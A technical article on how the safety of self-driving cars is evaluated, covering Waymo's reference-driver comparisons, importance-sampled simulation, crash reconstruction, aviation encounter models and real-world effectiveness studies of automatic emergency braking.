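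The San Francisco and Phoenix set contained more than 13,000 scenarios, and the software met the criterion. Kusano and colleagues give no collision counts by group, so the size of its advantage over NIEON is unclear. Scanlon and colleagues give counts for a set of 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler. Waymo's software avoided a collision in 12 of them and NIEON in 10. A difference of two cases is too small to establish much, though the software also had a lower injury risk in all six collisions that NIEON failed to avoid, mainly because it responded earlier.

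Waymo (2026) has since extended this 2022 method with ReD ("Reference Driver"), developed with TU Delft. With NIEON, an analyst has to mark by hand when the surprising event began and ended. ReD is fully automated and simulates how a driver revises beliefs about what others will do and chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo says ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and never enters the conflict. The model is based on *active inference*, which treats driving as an effort to minimise surprise. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), a preprint on a model of this kind, simulated three types of conflict, all between vehicles, so it does not test how such a model responds to a child on foot. Waymo's announcement does not mention any change to the scenario set or the pass criterion.

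### The reference driver in Santa Monica

Waymo made the same kind of comparison after the Santa Monica collision, saying that its car hit at under 6 mph and that an attentive human would have hit at about 14 mph. Waymo attributes the human figure to a peer-reviewed model but has not named the model or published the calculation. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks the model is something like NIEON (*Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*).

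If he is right, the modelled human reached the scene at 17 mph, because NIEON follows the automated car's movements until the conflict starts. Scanlon and colleagues designed it that way to isolate the driver's reaction. If the car brakes as hard as NIEON does, the difference between 14 and 6 mph corresponds to the modelled human starting to brake about a quarter of a second later than the car.

Koopman objects that a careful driver would have slowed before the child came into view. He argues in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that reflexes are only part of safe driving, since young drivers react faster than old ones but have much worse safety records.

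A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. It assumes that the modelled human approached at 17 mph, took one second to react, braked as NIEON does, and hit the child at 14 mph. With the same reaction time, braking and available distance, a driver approaching at 16 mph would have hit her at about 11 mph, one approaching at 15 mph would have hit her at about 7 mph, and one approaching at 14 mph would have stopped just short. A human driving only 2 mph slower would therefore have come close to matching Waymo's car. For reaction times between 0.7 and 1.5 seconds, the impact speed from a 15 mph approach ranges from about 3 to 8 mph. The calculation ignores that a slower car arrives later, when the child would have been somewhere else.

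It is unclear how fast an attentive human would have been going. According to the NTSB, the speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so Waymo's car was 8 mph below it. But a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, and a driver leaving that zone at its limit would still have been close to 15 mph. NHTSA also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, which would have given a driver reason to slow down. A commentator in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* points out that Waymo's cars, unlike many humans, obey the speed limit in school zones, and that a faster car would have done more harm. This is a fair defence if the comparison is with typical drivers, but Waymo's claim was about a fully attentive one.

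Waymo's research gives Koopman's objection some support. Scanlon and colleagues examined 36 avoidable collisions in which another road user started the conflict. Waymo's software prevented 20 of them through the way it drove beforehand and 12 more by braking hard or swerving. NIEON measures only this emergency response. In another case, the human driver had been travelling just below the speed limit. NIEON was assigned the software's speed, which was exactly at the limit, and had a slightly higher injury risk than the human.

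A reference driver that sets its own approach speed could test the objection directly. ReD may be able to do this, but Waymo reported no such run for Santa Monica in its announcement. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged. That would help establish what a careful driver could have anticipated.

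### What failures and passes establish

The claim that a system avoids every preventable collision in its operational design domain (ODD) covers every situation that could arise there. A single valid failure is enough to disprove it, even after thousands of passes, which show only that the system avoided such collisions under the conditions the testers tried.

For a failure to be valid, the situation must lie within the ODD, the equipment must have worked, and a competent driver must have been able to avoid the collision. In a simulation, the testers must also rule out the simulator as the cause. Waymo runs each software module at the slow end of its measured speeds, although the modules are unlikely to all be slow at once in a real car. Some simulated collisions might therefore not happen on the road, so it is wise to reproduce an important one on a track before calling it a defect. For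 the same reason, a pass at these slow speeds is stronger evidence of safety than a pass at typical speeds. Even a valid failure shows that a hazard exists but not how often it arises.

A system may also pass a test under conditions other than those the tester intended. Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, put Waymo's car through track tests written for driver-assistance systems. In the test with a hidden child, the car detected the child dummy before the parked vehicles hid it, and slowed down early. It also slowed because of the parked vehicles and, at some locations, a nearby intersection. To create the intended emergency, the testers added more vehicles to block the car's view and removed the intersection from its map. The car avoided contact in every run, before and after the changes. The altered runs are evidence of how it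 reacts at the prescribed speed, but not of whether it would slow down enough near a real school, because the testers had removed some of its reasons for slowing.

Other untested conditions lie between the tested ones. Waymo's 35 groups average about 370 scenarios each, while five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. Testers have to assume that a car that copes at 20 and 30 mph will also cope at 25. Li and colleagues found inconsistent results in most of the autopilots they tested, which shows that this assumption can be wrong.

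### Hazards nobody listed

Critics of staged tests object that a list of scenarios can't include hazards nobody has thought of or recorded. Kusano and colleagues measured how large this gap can be. Before the driverless launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, they reviewed 419 cases from road testing in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation without the takeover ended in a collision. Another road user had started the conflict in every case. The team's list of scenarios did not cover 106 of the cases, or 25%. In 46 of those 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the team had not anticipated.

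That is a large share for a company with more than ten years of road testing. But the gap may be smaller than the sample suggests, because the sample includes only situations in which the safety driver intervened, which are probably stranger than most.

Defenders of scenario-based testing reply that the list of test scenarios grows. The team added scenarios in response to the 106 cases, which it had found while trained drivers were still at the wheel. Kusano and colleagues say that the list converges on a representative set, but showing this would require repeated reviews in which the share of uncovered cases falls.

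The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, can give an earlier indication. It divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of events to approximate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. If, hypothetically, 40 of the 106 uncovered cases were each the only one of their kind, about one in ten future cases would still be of a kind missing from the enlarged list. A developer could publish this figure with each release.

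Adding a hazard to the test list after a field event comes too late for the people who met it first. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo's recall followed several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. A closed ramp is not hard to imagine, yet the problem appeared in service. The 2022 collision tests would have missed it because they covered only emergencies that other road users start. Even a well-known hazard can therefore go untested if it falls outside a test programme's scope.

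The Santa Monica collision is different because Waymo's tests already covered this kind of hazard. By 2022 Waymo had added scenarios in which pedestrians appear from behind double-parked vehicles. But the pass criterion compared the software with a reference driver that approached at the same speed, so it couldn't penalise the software for approaching too fast. More scenarios of the same kind would not have corrected that.

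Testers can also search for unknown failures before the fleet encounters them. In adaptive testing, a program uses the system's results so far to choose new scenarios that are more likely to make it fail. Kusano and colleagues decided against this for the collision tests because each release would then be tested on different scenarios and the scores would no longer be comparable. Waymo searches for unknown failures separately, partly by running new software on large amounts of recorded driving. Separating the two makes sense, although developers can tune their software to a fixed list of scenarios.

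Sharing scenarios between organisations would extend the search. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects linking scenario databases from different regions through a common interface, and developing measures of how well a chosen set covers an ODD. A test programme in one country could then include a hazard recorded in another before local cars encountered it. This should work well for hazards that come from local roads and habits, but it will do less to uncover a weakness peculiar to one system's sensors, because other companies may have had no reason to record situations that only that system handles poorly.

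## The case for weighting staged tests by how often their conditions occur

Testers can stage a danger far more often than it naturally occurs and still estimate how often the system would fail in ordinary service, as long as they know how much more common the test made it. A failure in a situation that the test made a thousand times too common counts as a thousandth of a failure. Supporters think this approach combines the speed of staged testing with the failure rate that regulators and insurers want from a road record, which they can compare with the rate for human drivers. The approach requires a measured distribution of naturally occurring situations and a record of how likely the test was to produce each one, neither of which is included in a plain list of test scenarios.

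### How the weights work

The technique is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability that situation x arises in ordinary operation, and q(x) the probability that the tester picks it. (In this section p(x) is a natural frequency, not a chance of failure.) Let I(x) be 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it copes. After n runs drawn from q, the estimated failure rate is

F ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

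Each run has weight p/q, where p is the probability of its situation in natural operation and q is its probability in the test. Multiplying the weight by q cancels the q, so each situation contributes to the result in proportion to p.

In an invented example, a tester sorts cut-ins by the gap the other driver leaves and stages 1,000 of them, most with gaps that are rare on the road.

| Gap | Natural share p | Share of test q | Weight p/q | Runs | Failures | Weighted failures |
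|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 98.9% | 20% | 4.945 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 400 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Tight | 0.1% | 40% | 0.0025 | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |

The weighted failures add up to 0.2 in 1,000 runs, or one failure in 5,000 cut-ins. The raw count of 44 in 1,000 is 220 times higher. The weighted figure has a standard error of about a quarter of its size. A tester who staged the cut-ins in their natural proportions would need about 73,000 runs to get an equally precise estimate, and would most likely see no failures in the first 1,000.

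### Where the estimate goes wrong

If tight gaps make up 0.3% of cut-ins in the service area instead of the assumed 0.1%, the true rate is one failure in 2,500, twice the estimate. A million more runs would only make the tester more confident in the wrong number, because the error comes from the assumed share. But a tester who later learns the right share can reweight the runs already done, which is useful when a fleet moves to another city.

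An error in q is harder to notice. Suppose the system also has an unsuspected fault that makes it lose track of the other car and hit it in one of every 1,000 wide-gap cut-ins. Wide gaps are so common that this fault causes about one failure per 1,000 cut-ins overall, five times as many as the known weaknesses combined. If the tester left out wide gaps because they seemed too easy, the estimate would stay at one in 5,000 however long the testing went on.

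Even the 200 wide-gap runs in the table give only an 18% chance of seeing the fault. A single such failure has a weight of 4.945 and would raise the estimate to about one in 190. Without one, the estimate stays near one in 5,000 with a small margin of error, while the true rate is about one in 840. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test would match the true rate. But a tester normally runs the test once and will probably get a number that is far too low.

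Testers can reduce this problem by drawing some runs from the natural distribution. If half the runs are natural, no failure can get a weight above 2, and the tester in this example has a 45% chance of seeing the fault.

### From single cut-ins to continuous traffic

A drive through traffic has thousands of variables, compared with two or three for a cut-in, because every nearby driver keeps making decisions. The weight of the whole drive is the product of the ratios for all those decisions, so it varies enormously from run to run. If a simulator doubled or halved the probability of each decision by ten drivers at ten moments, the weights could range from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰, and a few heavily weighted runs would determine the result.

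Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this problem by changing very little of drivers' natural behavior. In their simulation, almost every driver behaves as recorded drivers do almost all the time. At selected moments, the simulator raises the probability that a selected driver makes a dangerous move. If a driver would naturally swerve across once in 10,000 such moments and the simulator makes it happen half the time, a resulting crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The approach depends on few vehicles being critical to any one crash. In the United States in 2018, about 91.5% of traffic deaths occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

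The natural behaviour came from instrumented cars in Michigan. The team kept the recordings of highway driving at 20 to 40 m/s, on dry roads and in daylight, which contained about 14,000 lane changes. Every second, each simulated driver chooses one of 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations), with probabilities that match the recorded frequencies for similar gaps and speeds. This gives a credible p for dry highways by day, but no weights for rain or darkness.

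Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to control when and how a simulated driver misbehaves. Almost all driving is uneventful and gives such a network nothing to learn from, so they trained it only on the critical moments. In one experiment they discarded 99.3% of the time steps.

The basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The automated car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 drives in adversarial traffic and 1.58 of every 10 million in natural traffic, so each crash in adversarial traffic had to count, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. Reaching the same precision took 190 million drives in natural traffic and about 91,000 in adversarial traffic. That works out to about 30 crashes in natural traffic and about 290 in adversarial traffic. More crashes are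 needed with weighting because some count much more than others, but crashes are so much more frequent in adversarial traffic that the method still takes only about 1/2,100 as many drives.

Feng and colleagues checked the weighted answer against 234 million unweighted drives in the natural traffic. At the reported rate, those drives would include about 37 crashes, so the figure they checked against was itself uncertain by about a third. They also found that one way of training the network led to an underestimate of the crash rate, an actual case in which a badly chosen q made the system look safer than it was. They use "unbiased" to mean that the weighted result has the same expected value as driving in the *simulated* natural traffic. If that traffic differs from real traffic, the weighted result will include the resulting error.

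### The Michigan assessment

By October 2026 the group had applied the method to a complete driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment that an outside body could run without access to a company's software. *Part II* (2026) reports results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source system, tested mostly in a simulated copy of Mcity, a University of Michigan test track built like a small town. The tests covered daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather on streets with a 30 mph limit.

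The assessment has two parts, and only one of them uses importance sampling. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test for people. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across oncoming traffic. For cut-ins, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 examples from a public set of driving recordings and described each by the gap and the relative speed at the start. They then graded possible cases by how hard the automated car would have to brake to avoid a collision:

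- trivial, up to 0.27 m/s²;
- low risk, up to 1.96 m/s²;
- medium risk, up to 4.41 m/s²;
- high risk, up to 7.06 m/s², about the limit of tyre grip on a dry road;
- infeasible, beyond that limit.

The boundaries between low, medium and high risk come from how hard human drivers braked in the recordings. The test skips trivial and infeasible cases and samples high-risk ones most densely. Across the 14 skills there were 783 cases, each run three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14. It handled cut-ins, red lights and pedestrians on a crosswalk without a collision, but it failed these eight:

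| Situation | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turns left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| The car turns right | 37 | 32% |
| The car merges into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right in front of the car | 72 | 3% |
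| The car turns left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

These percentages describe the chosen cases and, without exposure figures, don't even rank the weaknesses by danger.

Liu and colleagues attach a 95% confidence level to a pass, a much stronger claim than a clean run of a few dozen cases would normally support. The claim depends on the assumption that a system that passes one case will also pass every similar case, with "similar" defined more narrowly as the risk rises. In the cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Two findings count against this assumption. Li and colleagues found that autopilots often failed easier versions of tests they had passed. The Michigan team itself found that Autoware.Universe sometimes got stuck replanning its path in a small roundabout when another car edged in at one particular relative position, but not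 at neighbouring positions.

That fault was found in the Driving Intelligence Test, the weighted half of the assessment, in which the system drives complete laps through simulated traffic. At each moment, for every manoeuvre a surrounding vehicle might make, the simulator multiplies how often a human would make it by how likely it is to cause a crash. It adds up the results for each vehicle, then makes dangerous moves more likely for the vehicle with the highest total. The crash estimate comes from a model of human driving because the testers can't see inside the real system. The search therefore concentrates on situations that would be dangerous for a person, and the weights don't stop it from missing situations that only a computer finds difficult. The roundabout fault, which the developers have since fixed, shows that the search can still find some failures peculiar to machines.

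After about 3,500 laps, the weighted estimate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 333,000 miles (3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile), so the system's estimated rate was about a thousand times as high. The testers made the task easier by giving the system the true positions of other road users, so none of these crashes came from failing to detect them.

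The thousandfold ratio is probably too high, because the simulated count includes contacts at less than 5 mph, which human drivers often don't report. For minor contacts, a fairer benchmark might be the one Jäger and colleagues used for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, which is one crash of any kind every 15,414 miles. Autoware.Universe would still crash about 46 times as often as those drivers. No plausible correction makes it safe, and Liu and colleagues do not present it as equal to commercial systems.

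The physical trial was small and was presented as a demonstration. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, faced five cases of a dummy car turning left across its path and five of a dummy child stepping into the road. It passed all ten. Autoware.Universe had failed both skills in simulation, and a system with its collision rates would have passed five left-turn cases only about 2% of the time. Ten cases were therefore enough to show that the Tesla was better at these two tasks, but five passes in each task still leave an upper bound of 45% on its chance of failure there.

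The team also drove a real car running Autoware.Universe around the empty track while it reacted to virtual traffic. It crashed in several ways that resembled the crashes in simulation. In one crash, the car had a green light and braked for a virtual car running a red light, but still hit it. The testers again bypassed the car's perception system, so the trial mainly tested how the planning software works with a real vehicle's brakes and steering.

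### What matching the human crash rate validates

The weights are only as accurate as the simulated traffic, and the main evidence for that traffic is a comparison with human crashes. When simulated human drivers controlled every car in the virtual Mcity, they had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, within 3% of the Michigan rate. The mix of crash types also resembled Ann Arbor's.

This agreement is partly a result of tuning. Recordings of ordinary driving contain too few crashes to learn from, so Liu and colleagues gave each simulated driver a small probability of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle for a while. They then repeatedly scaled the probabilities of the various human errors up or down until the simulated crashes matched real crash frequencies as closely as possible. The match shows that the calibration worked, and it rules out a simulator in which people crash ten times too often. It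 would count as a successful prediction only if it involved data the team had not used for tuning. They could, for example, calibrate the traffic on one city's crashes and predict another's, or predict the number of near misses.

A simulation can also get the total crash rate right because its errors cancel out. A crash between two human drivers usually happens because one makes a mistake and the other fails to escape it. If simulated drivers make half as many mistakes as real ones but fail to escape twice as often, their crash rate will be exactly right. But if an automated car replaces the driver who has to escape, it will meet half as many mistakes as it would on a real street, so its crash rate in the test will be half its true rate.

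The simulated drivers also learned from people sharing the road with other people, so they may not react to a machine as real drivers would. Autoware.Universe is often far more cautious than a human, braking hard for cut-ins and waiting several seconds after a pedestrian has crossed. Real drivers might tailgate such a car or swerve around it, and crash statistics from human traffic don't measure how often they would.

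These doubts hardly matter for Autoware.Universe, because even a tenfold error would not change the verdict. For a system close to human performance, however, a twofold error could reverse it. Weighted simulation is therefore more convincing when it rejects a bad system than in close cases, where a regulator would most want a number.

Estimates of p are also least reliable for rare conditions, where the weights matter most. Even a set of 11,701 recorded cut-ins has a 31% chance of containing no example of a kind that occurs once in 10,000 cut-ins. Analysts then have to extend a fitted curve to conditions for which they have no data, much as they do when they forecast crashes from near misses.

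### Putting the system into recorded crashes

Crash reconstruction starts from crashes that happened, so it needs no model of natural traffic. Analysts use police records and physical evidence to work out how each vehicle moved before the impact, then simulate the event with the automated system in place of one driver. Waymo's 2021 study, led by Scanlon, did this for 72 fatal crashes in Chandler from a ten-year period. The researchers put the system in the role of the driver who started the conflict in 52 cases and the driver who had to respond in 39.

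Because the study included nearly every suitable fatal crash in the area, each type appears about as often as it did on the road, and the results need no reweighting. Waymo's system avoided the crash in all 52 cases where it took the initiating role and in 32 of the 39 (82%) where it took the responding role. With only 39 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the responding role is roughly 67% to 91%.

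But the sample consists entirely of situations in which a human driver crashed, so in importance sampling terms, q is zero wherever humans succeed. The sample can show how many of those crashes the system would have prevented, but not how many it would cause in situations that people handle easily. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 100 crashes and come through 10 million other encounters unharmed. A system that prevents 82 of the crashes but fails in one of every 100,000 of the other encounters would have 18 of the original crashes and 100 new ones, for a total of 118, even though it would look much safer on the sample.

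The result for the driver who started the conflict is especially vulnerable to this. Many fatal crashes begin with speeding, running a red light or drinking. A system that does none of these things avoids the conflict almost by definition. That is a benefit, and probably a large one, but it is little evidence of what mistakes the system itself makes. The analyst reconstructing a crash must also decide what the other driver does, such as whether they would still have pulled out if the automated car arrived a second later than the original.

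### Aircraft encounter models

Aviation engineers deal with this gap by sampling encounters of all kinds, including those that would end harmlessly. They are testing collision avoidance systems, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft and tell them to climb or descend. *Airspace Encounter Models for Estimating Collision Risk* (Kochenderfer et al., 2010) describes models that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built from US radar records. The models represent how altitude, speed, turn rate and climb rate vary together when two aircraft come close. Engineers draw large numbers of artificial encounters from them and simulate each one twice, with and without the avoidance system.

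Engineers testing a collision avoidance system count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They divide the number with the system by the number without it to get the risk ratio. If 1,000 typical encounters produce two near collisions without the system and 0.2 with it, the risk ratio is 0.1. Because the sample includes harmless encounters, the engineers can tell near collisions that the system failed to prevent from those it caused by sending an aircraft the wrong way, which crash reconstruction can't do. They then multiply the number of near collisions per encounter by the measured number of encounters per flight hour to get near collisions per flight hour.

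Engineers use staged flights to check the simulator. Crews fly two aircraft towards each other on planned courses, with a safe distance built in, to see whether the sensors, the alerts and the pilots' responses agree with the simulation. Engineers don't use these flights to measure a collision rate, because there are far too few of them. They use radar data to determine how much each simulated encounter should count.

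The same division of work suits road vehicles, but streets are harder to model than airspace. An aircraft encounter usually involves two aircraft, and a few variables can describe their paths, while a car at a junction may have to deal with twenty people at once. As on the roads, p can also change in aviation, so a model built from the radar tracks of crewed aircraft may be a poor guide to airspace full of delivery drones.

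### The dispute over statistical foundations

Most scenario-based testing of cars doesn't weight scenarios by how often their conditions occur, and in 2025 Zhao and colleagues argued that it therefore lacks a statistical foundation. Testers can't tell when they have run enough scenarios or how much risk remains afterwards. They can't assume that scenario testing improves safety more than ordinary driving does, and they have no rigorous way to calculate how much error a simulator's inaccuracies cause in the estimated risk.

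A developer may have tested every combination on a list, but this coverage doesn't show how likely the car is to crash in the next situation it faces. A long list of repaired faults doesn't show this either. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of IBM software in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A team could fix hundreds of these and leave the product hardly more reliable, while one fault that appears every five years causes most of the harm.

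Scenario generators make this problem worse if they search for collisions without regard to frequency. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, in *Synthetic vs. Real*, compared computer-generated collisions from a public collection with collisions that companies had reported while testing automated cars in California. Individual scenarios were often similar, but the distributions of features such as weather, lighting and type of collision differed significantly. Such a collection may be good for finding faults, but its failure rate is not an estimate of the failure rate on the road unless the scenarios are weighted by how often their conditions occur.

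One could reply that scenario tests were never meant to yield a rate. Waymo's collision avoidance programme tests whether its software does at least as well as a reference driver in the same emergencies, and a developer can act on the result without knowing how often each emergency occurs. Zhao and colleagues accept that scenario testing is suited to finding faults. But tests that yield no rate leave the remaining risk unmeasured, so a company that relies on them needs other evidence before it can claim that its cars crash less often than human drivers do.

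The Michigan method is a more direct answer because it estimates the remaining risk as a crash rate and supplies a stopping rule, since testers can continue until the margin of error is small enough. Zhao and colleagues concede that scenario tests can measure reliability if the tester accounts for how often situations occur, both between types of scenario and within each type. So the disagreement is less about whether weighting is valid than about whether anyone can measure p well enough, particularly when new roads and roadworks keep changing it.

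Zhao and colleagues propose certifying the simulator by running comparable scenarios on the road and in simulation and checking whether the two failure rates agree within a set tolerance. In their illustration, 17 of 500 road scenarios end in a near miss (3.4%), compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With a tolerance of two percentage points and a required confidence of 95%, the simulator fails, and it still fails when the number of simulated runs is doubled. An improved simulator gives a rate of 2.9% and passes.

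In the same illustration, the testers run the certified simulator 50,000 times and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a very narrow margin of error. But they then have to add the two-point tolerance on each side, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%. The 500 road scenarios alone had already given a range of about 1.8% to 5%, at a higher level of confidence, so the simulated runs added almost nothing. A tighter tolerance would help, but certifying it would take many more road scenarios. Crashes are so much rarer than near misses that even a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points would be too wide to be useful for them.

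Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, came to a similar view in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. They reviewed methods for reducing the road testing that developers need to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Several looked promising, but all had missing steps or other serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace road testing. Yet the test distance usually calculated for highly automated cars is too long to drive. A draft international standard suggests that cars that drive themselves but still need a person ready to take over should get about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems, an amount based on existing practice rather than a calculation of risk.

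## Whether results on the test track predict results on the road

A staged test is good evidence of safety only if systems that do well in it also crash less on the road. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, is the best technology for checking this, because laboratories have tested it for years and millions of cars have it. Most field studies compare cars that have AEB with cars that don't, which shows whether AEB works but not whether cars with better test scores crash less.

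### Rear-end crashes

When AEB was an optional extra, some cars of a given model had it and others did not. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared the two groups using police-reported crashes in 22 US states between 2010 and 2014. Cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer front-to-rear crashes than the same models without the system. Cars with low-speed braking, which worked up to 19 mph and gave no warning, had 43% fewer, and cars that gave a warning and also braked at higher speeds had 50% fewer. Since warnings alone prevent crashes, part of the combined system's benefit probably comes from drivers who brake when they hear the alarm, and a track test in which the driver doesn't brake can't measure that part.

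Cicchino measured exposure in insured vehicle years, the time each car was insured. Comparing cars of the same model removes most differences between vehicles but not between their owners. People who pay extra for a safety feature may drive less, or more carefully.

The largest US study handles exposure differently. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is a joint project of carmakers and NHTSA, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it. For PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), analysts linked nine makers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. They had no mileage, so they used induced exposure, the method Jang applied to driverless cars. Let S be the number of times a group of cars struck another vehicle from behind, and C the number of times another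 vehicle struck them from behind. Then

effectiveness = 1 − (S/C with AEB) ÷ (S/C without AEB)

For other systems, the analysts replaced S with the kind of crash each system should prevent. The table shows the reductions calculated from the raw counts alongside the published figures, which PARTS adjusted for differences between the groups.

| System and type of crash | Crashes per 100 rear impacts, without system | With system | Raw reduction | Adjusted reduction, with 95% interval |
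|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB: striking a vehicle from behind | 75.6 | 31.6 | 58% | 49% (48–50%) |
| Pedestrian AEB: hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 1.952 | 1.435 | 26% | 9% (3–14%) |
| Lane-departure warning with lane keeping: leaving the road | 22.8 | 15.5 | 32% | 5% (3–8%) |

Cars with these systems are newer on average, and newer cars crash less for other reasons too. PARTS therefore adjusted for model year, vehicle type, the driver's age and gender, alcohol or drugs, distraction, weather, light and road features. For rear-end crashes, the adjustment is small compared with the effect that remains. For pedestrian crashes, it removes about two thirds of the apparent benefit, so the result depends heavily on whether the adjustment is right. The adjustment is hardest to get right for model years from 2020 on, when few cars lacked AEB. For those years, PARTS assumed that the earlier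 trend between model years continued.

Induced exposure also depends on AEB not changing how often a car gets hit from behind. If sudden braking made equipped cars 5% more likely to be hit, the true reduction in rear-end crashes would be about 46% instead of 49%, but the reduction in pedestrian crashes would be about 4% instead of 9%. Drivers who switch a system off cause an error in the other direction. PARTS had to count their cars as equipped, which makes the system look less effective than it is when on.

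Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has improved over time, preventing 46% of rear-end crashes in cars from model years 2015–2017 and 52% in those from 2021–2023. Using the same data, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) put the reduction at 49.1% for all rear-end crashes and 55.3% for those with a moderate or worse injury. Two ways of measuring exposure therefore give a reduction of about half, and AEB prevents crashes that injure people as well as minor ones.

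### Whether a better score means fewer crashes

PARTS checked the tests most directly. Under NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, makers test their own cars and NHTSA verifies some of the results. In one test, a car travelling at 45 mph approaches a vehicle moving at 20 mph and must slow down by a set amount without help from the driver. In another, the driver brakes too gently and the car must brake harder. PARTS matched results for model years 2018–2023 to the crash data and found that AEB was less effective in models that failed either test.

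The tests seem to identify some poor systems, but several things weaken this evidence. AEB was more effective than average in models with no recorded test results, so the groups probably differ in ways unrelated to the test. PARTS also found that AEB was less effective in heavier vehicles, but it analysed weight and test results separately, so weight could account for part of the difference if heavy vehicles failed more often. Even if the link is real, a pass or fail doesn't predict how many crashes a particular model will prevent. PARTS keeps its results anonymous, so outsiders can't compare a named model's score with its crash record.

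A test also stops distinguishing between cars once they all pass it. IIHS originally rated AEB in runs at 12 and 25 mph towards a dummy car. By the end of 2022, every car it tested earned the top rating, yet AEB in cars from those years failed to prevent almost half of rear-end crashes. The low test speeds were also a poor guide to how AEB performed on the road. AEB was preventing crashes at higher speeds, which the test did not cover, and PARTS found it less effective on roads with lower speed limits.

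The replacement test has runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph and uses a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets as well as a car. Road data support the new targets, since IIHS had found that AEB prevented fewer crashes with motorcycles and trucks than with cars, and PARTS later found the same, although from few such crashes. In the first round, four small SUVs rated poor and three marginal. IIHS reports that more than 77% of the 2026 models tested so far rate acceptable or good. Makers may have improved their systems generally or designed them for this test, and only crash data from the newer cars can show how much drivers have benefited.

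### Pedestrians on unlit roads

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the clearest case of a track rating that failed to predict road performance. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) compared vehicles with and without the system among models on which it was optional, measuring exposure both by insured vehicle years and by induced exposure. The two methods gave similar results, with 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29% to 30% fewer pedestrian injury crashes among vehicles with the system.

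But the benefit depended on the conditions. *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), by IIHS and its sister body for insurance data, HLDI, puts the reduction at 32% to 33% in daylight or under street lights. Cicchino found no evidence of a benefit in the dark without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning.

This pattern is also evidence against the idea that careful owners alone explain the benefit. If equipped cars hit fewer pedestrians only because cautious people had bought them, they should have hit fewer on unlit roads too. But no benefit was found on those roads, where a camera would have the most trouble detecting pedestrians. Crashes on unlit roads are only part of the sample, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but the contrast suggests that most of the daytime reduction comes from the braking system.

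Darkness matters more for deaths than for crashes in general. According to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads. If automatic emergency braking (AEB) had no effect in those conditions but prevented 33% of fatal pedestrian crashes everywhere else, it would prevent less than 22% of the total. A daytime test doesn't measure how AEB performs in the conditions where many of these deaths occur.

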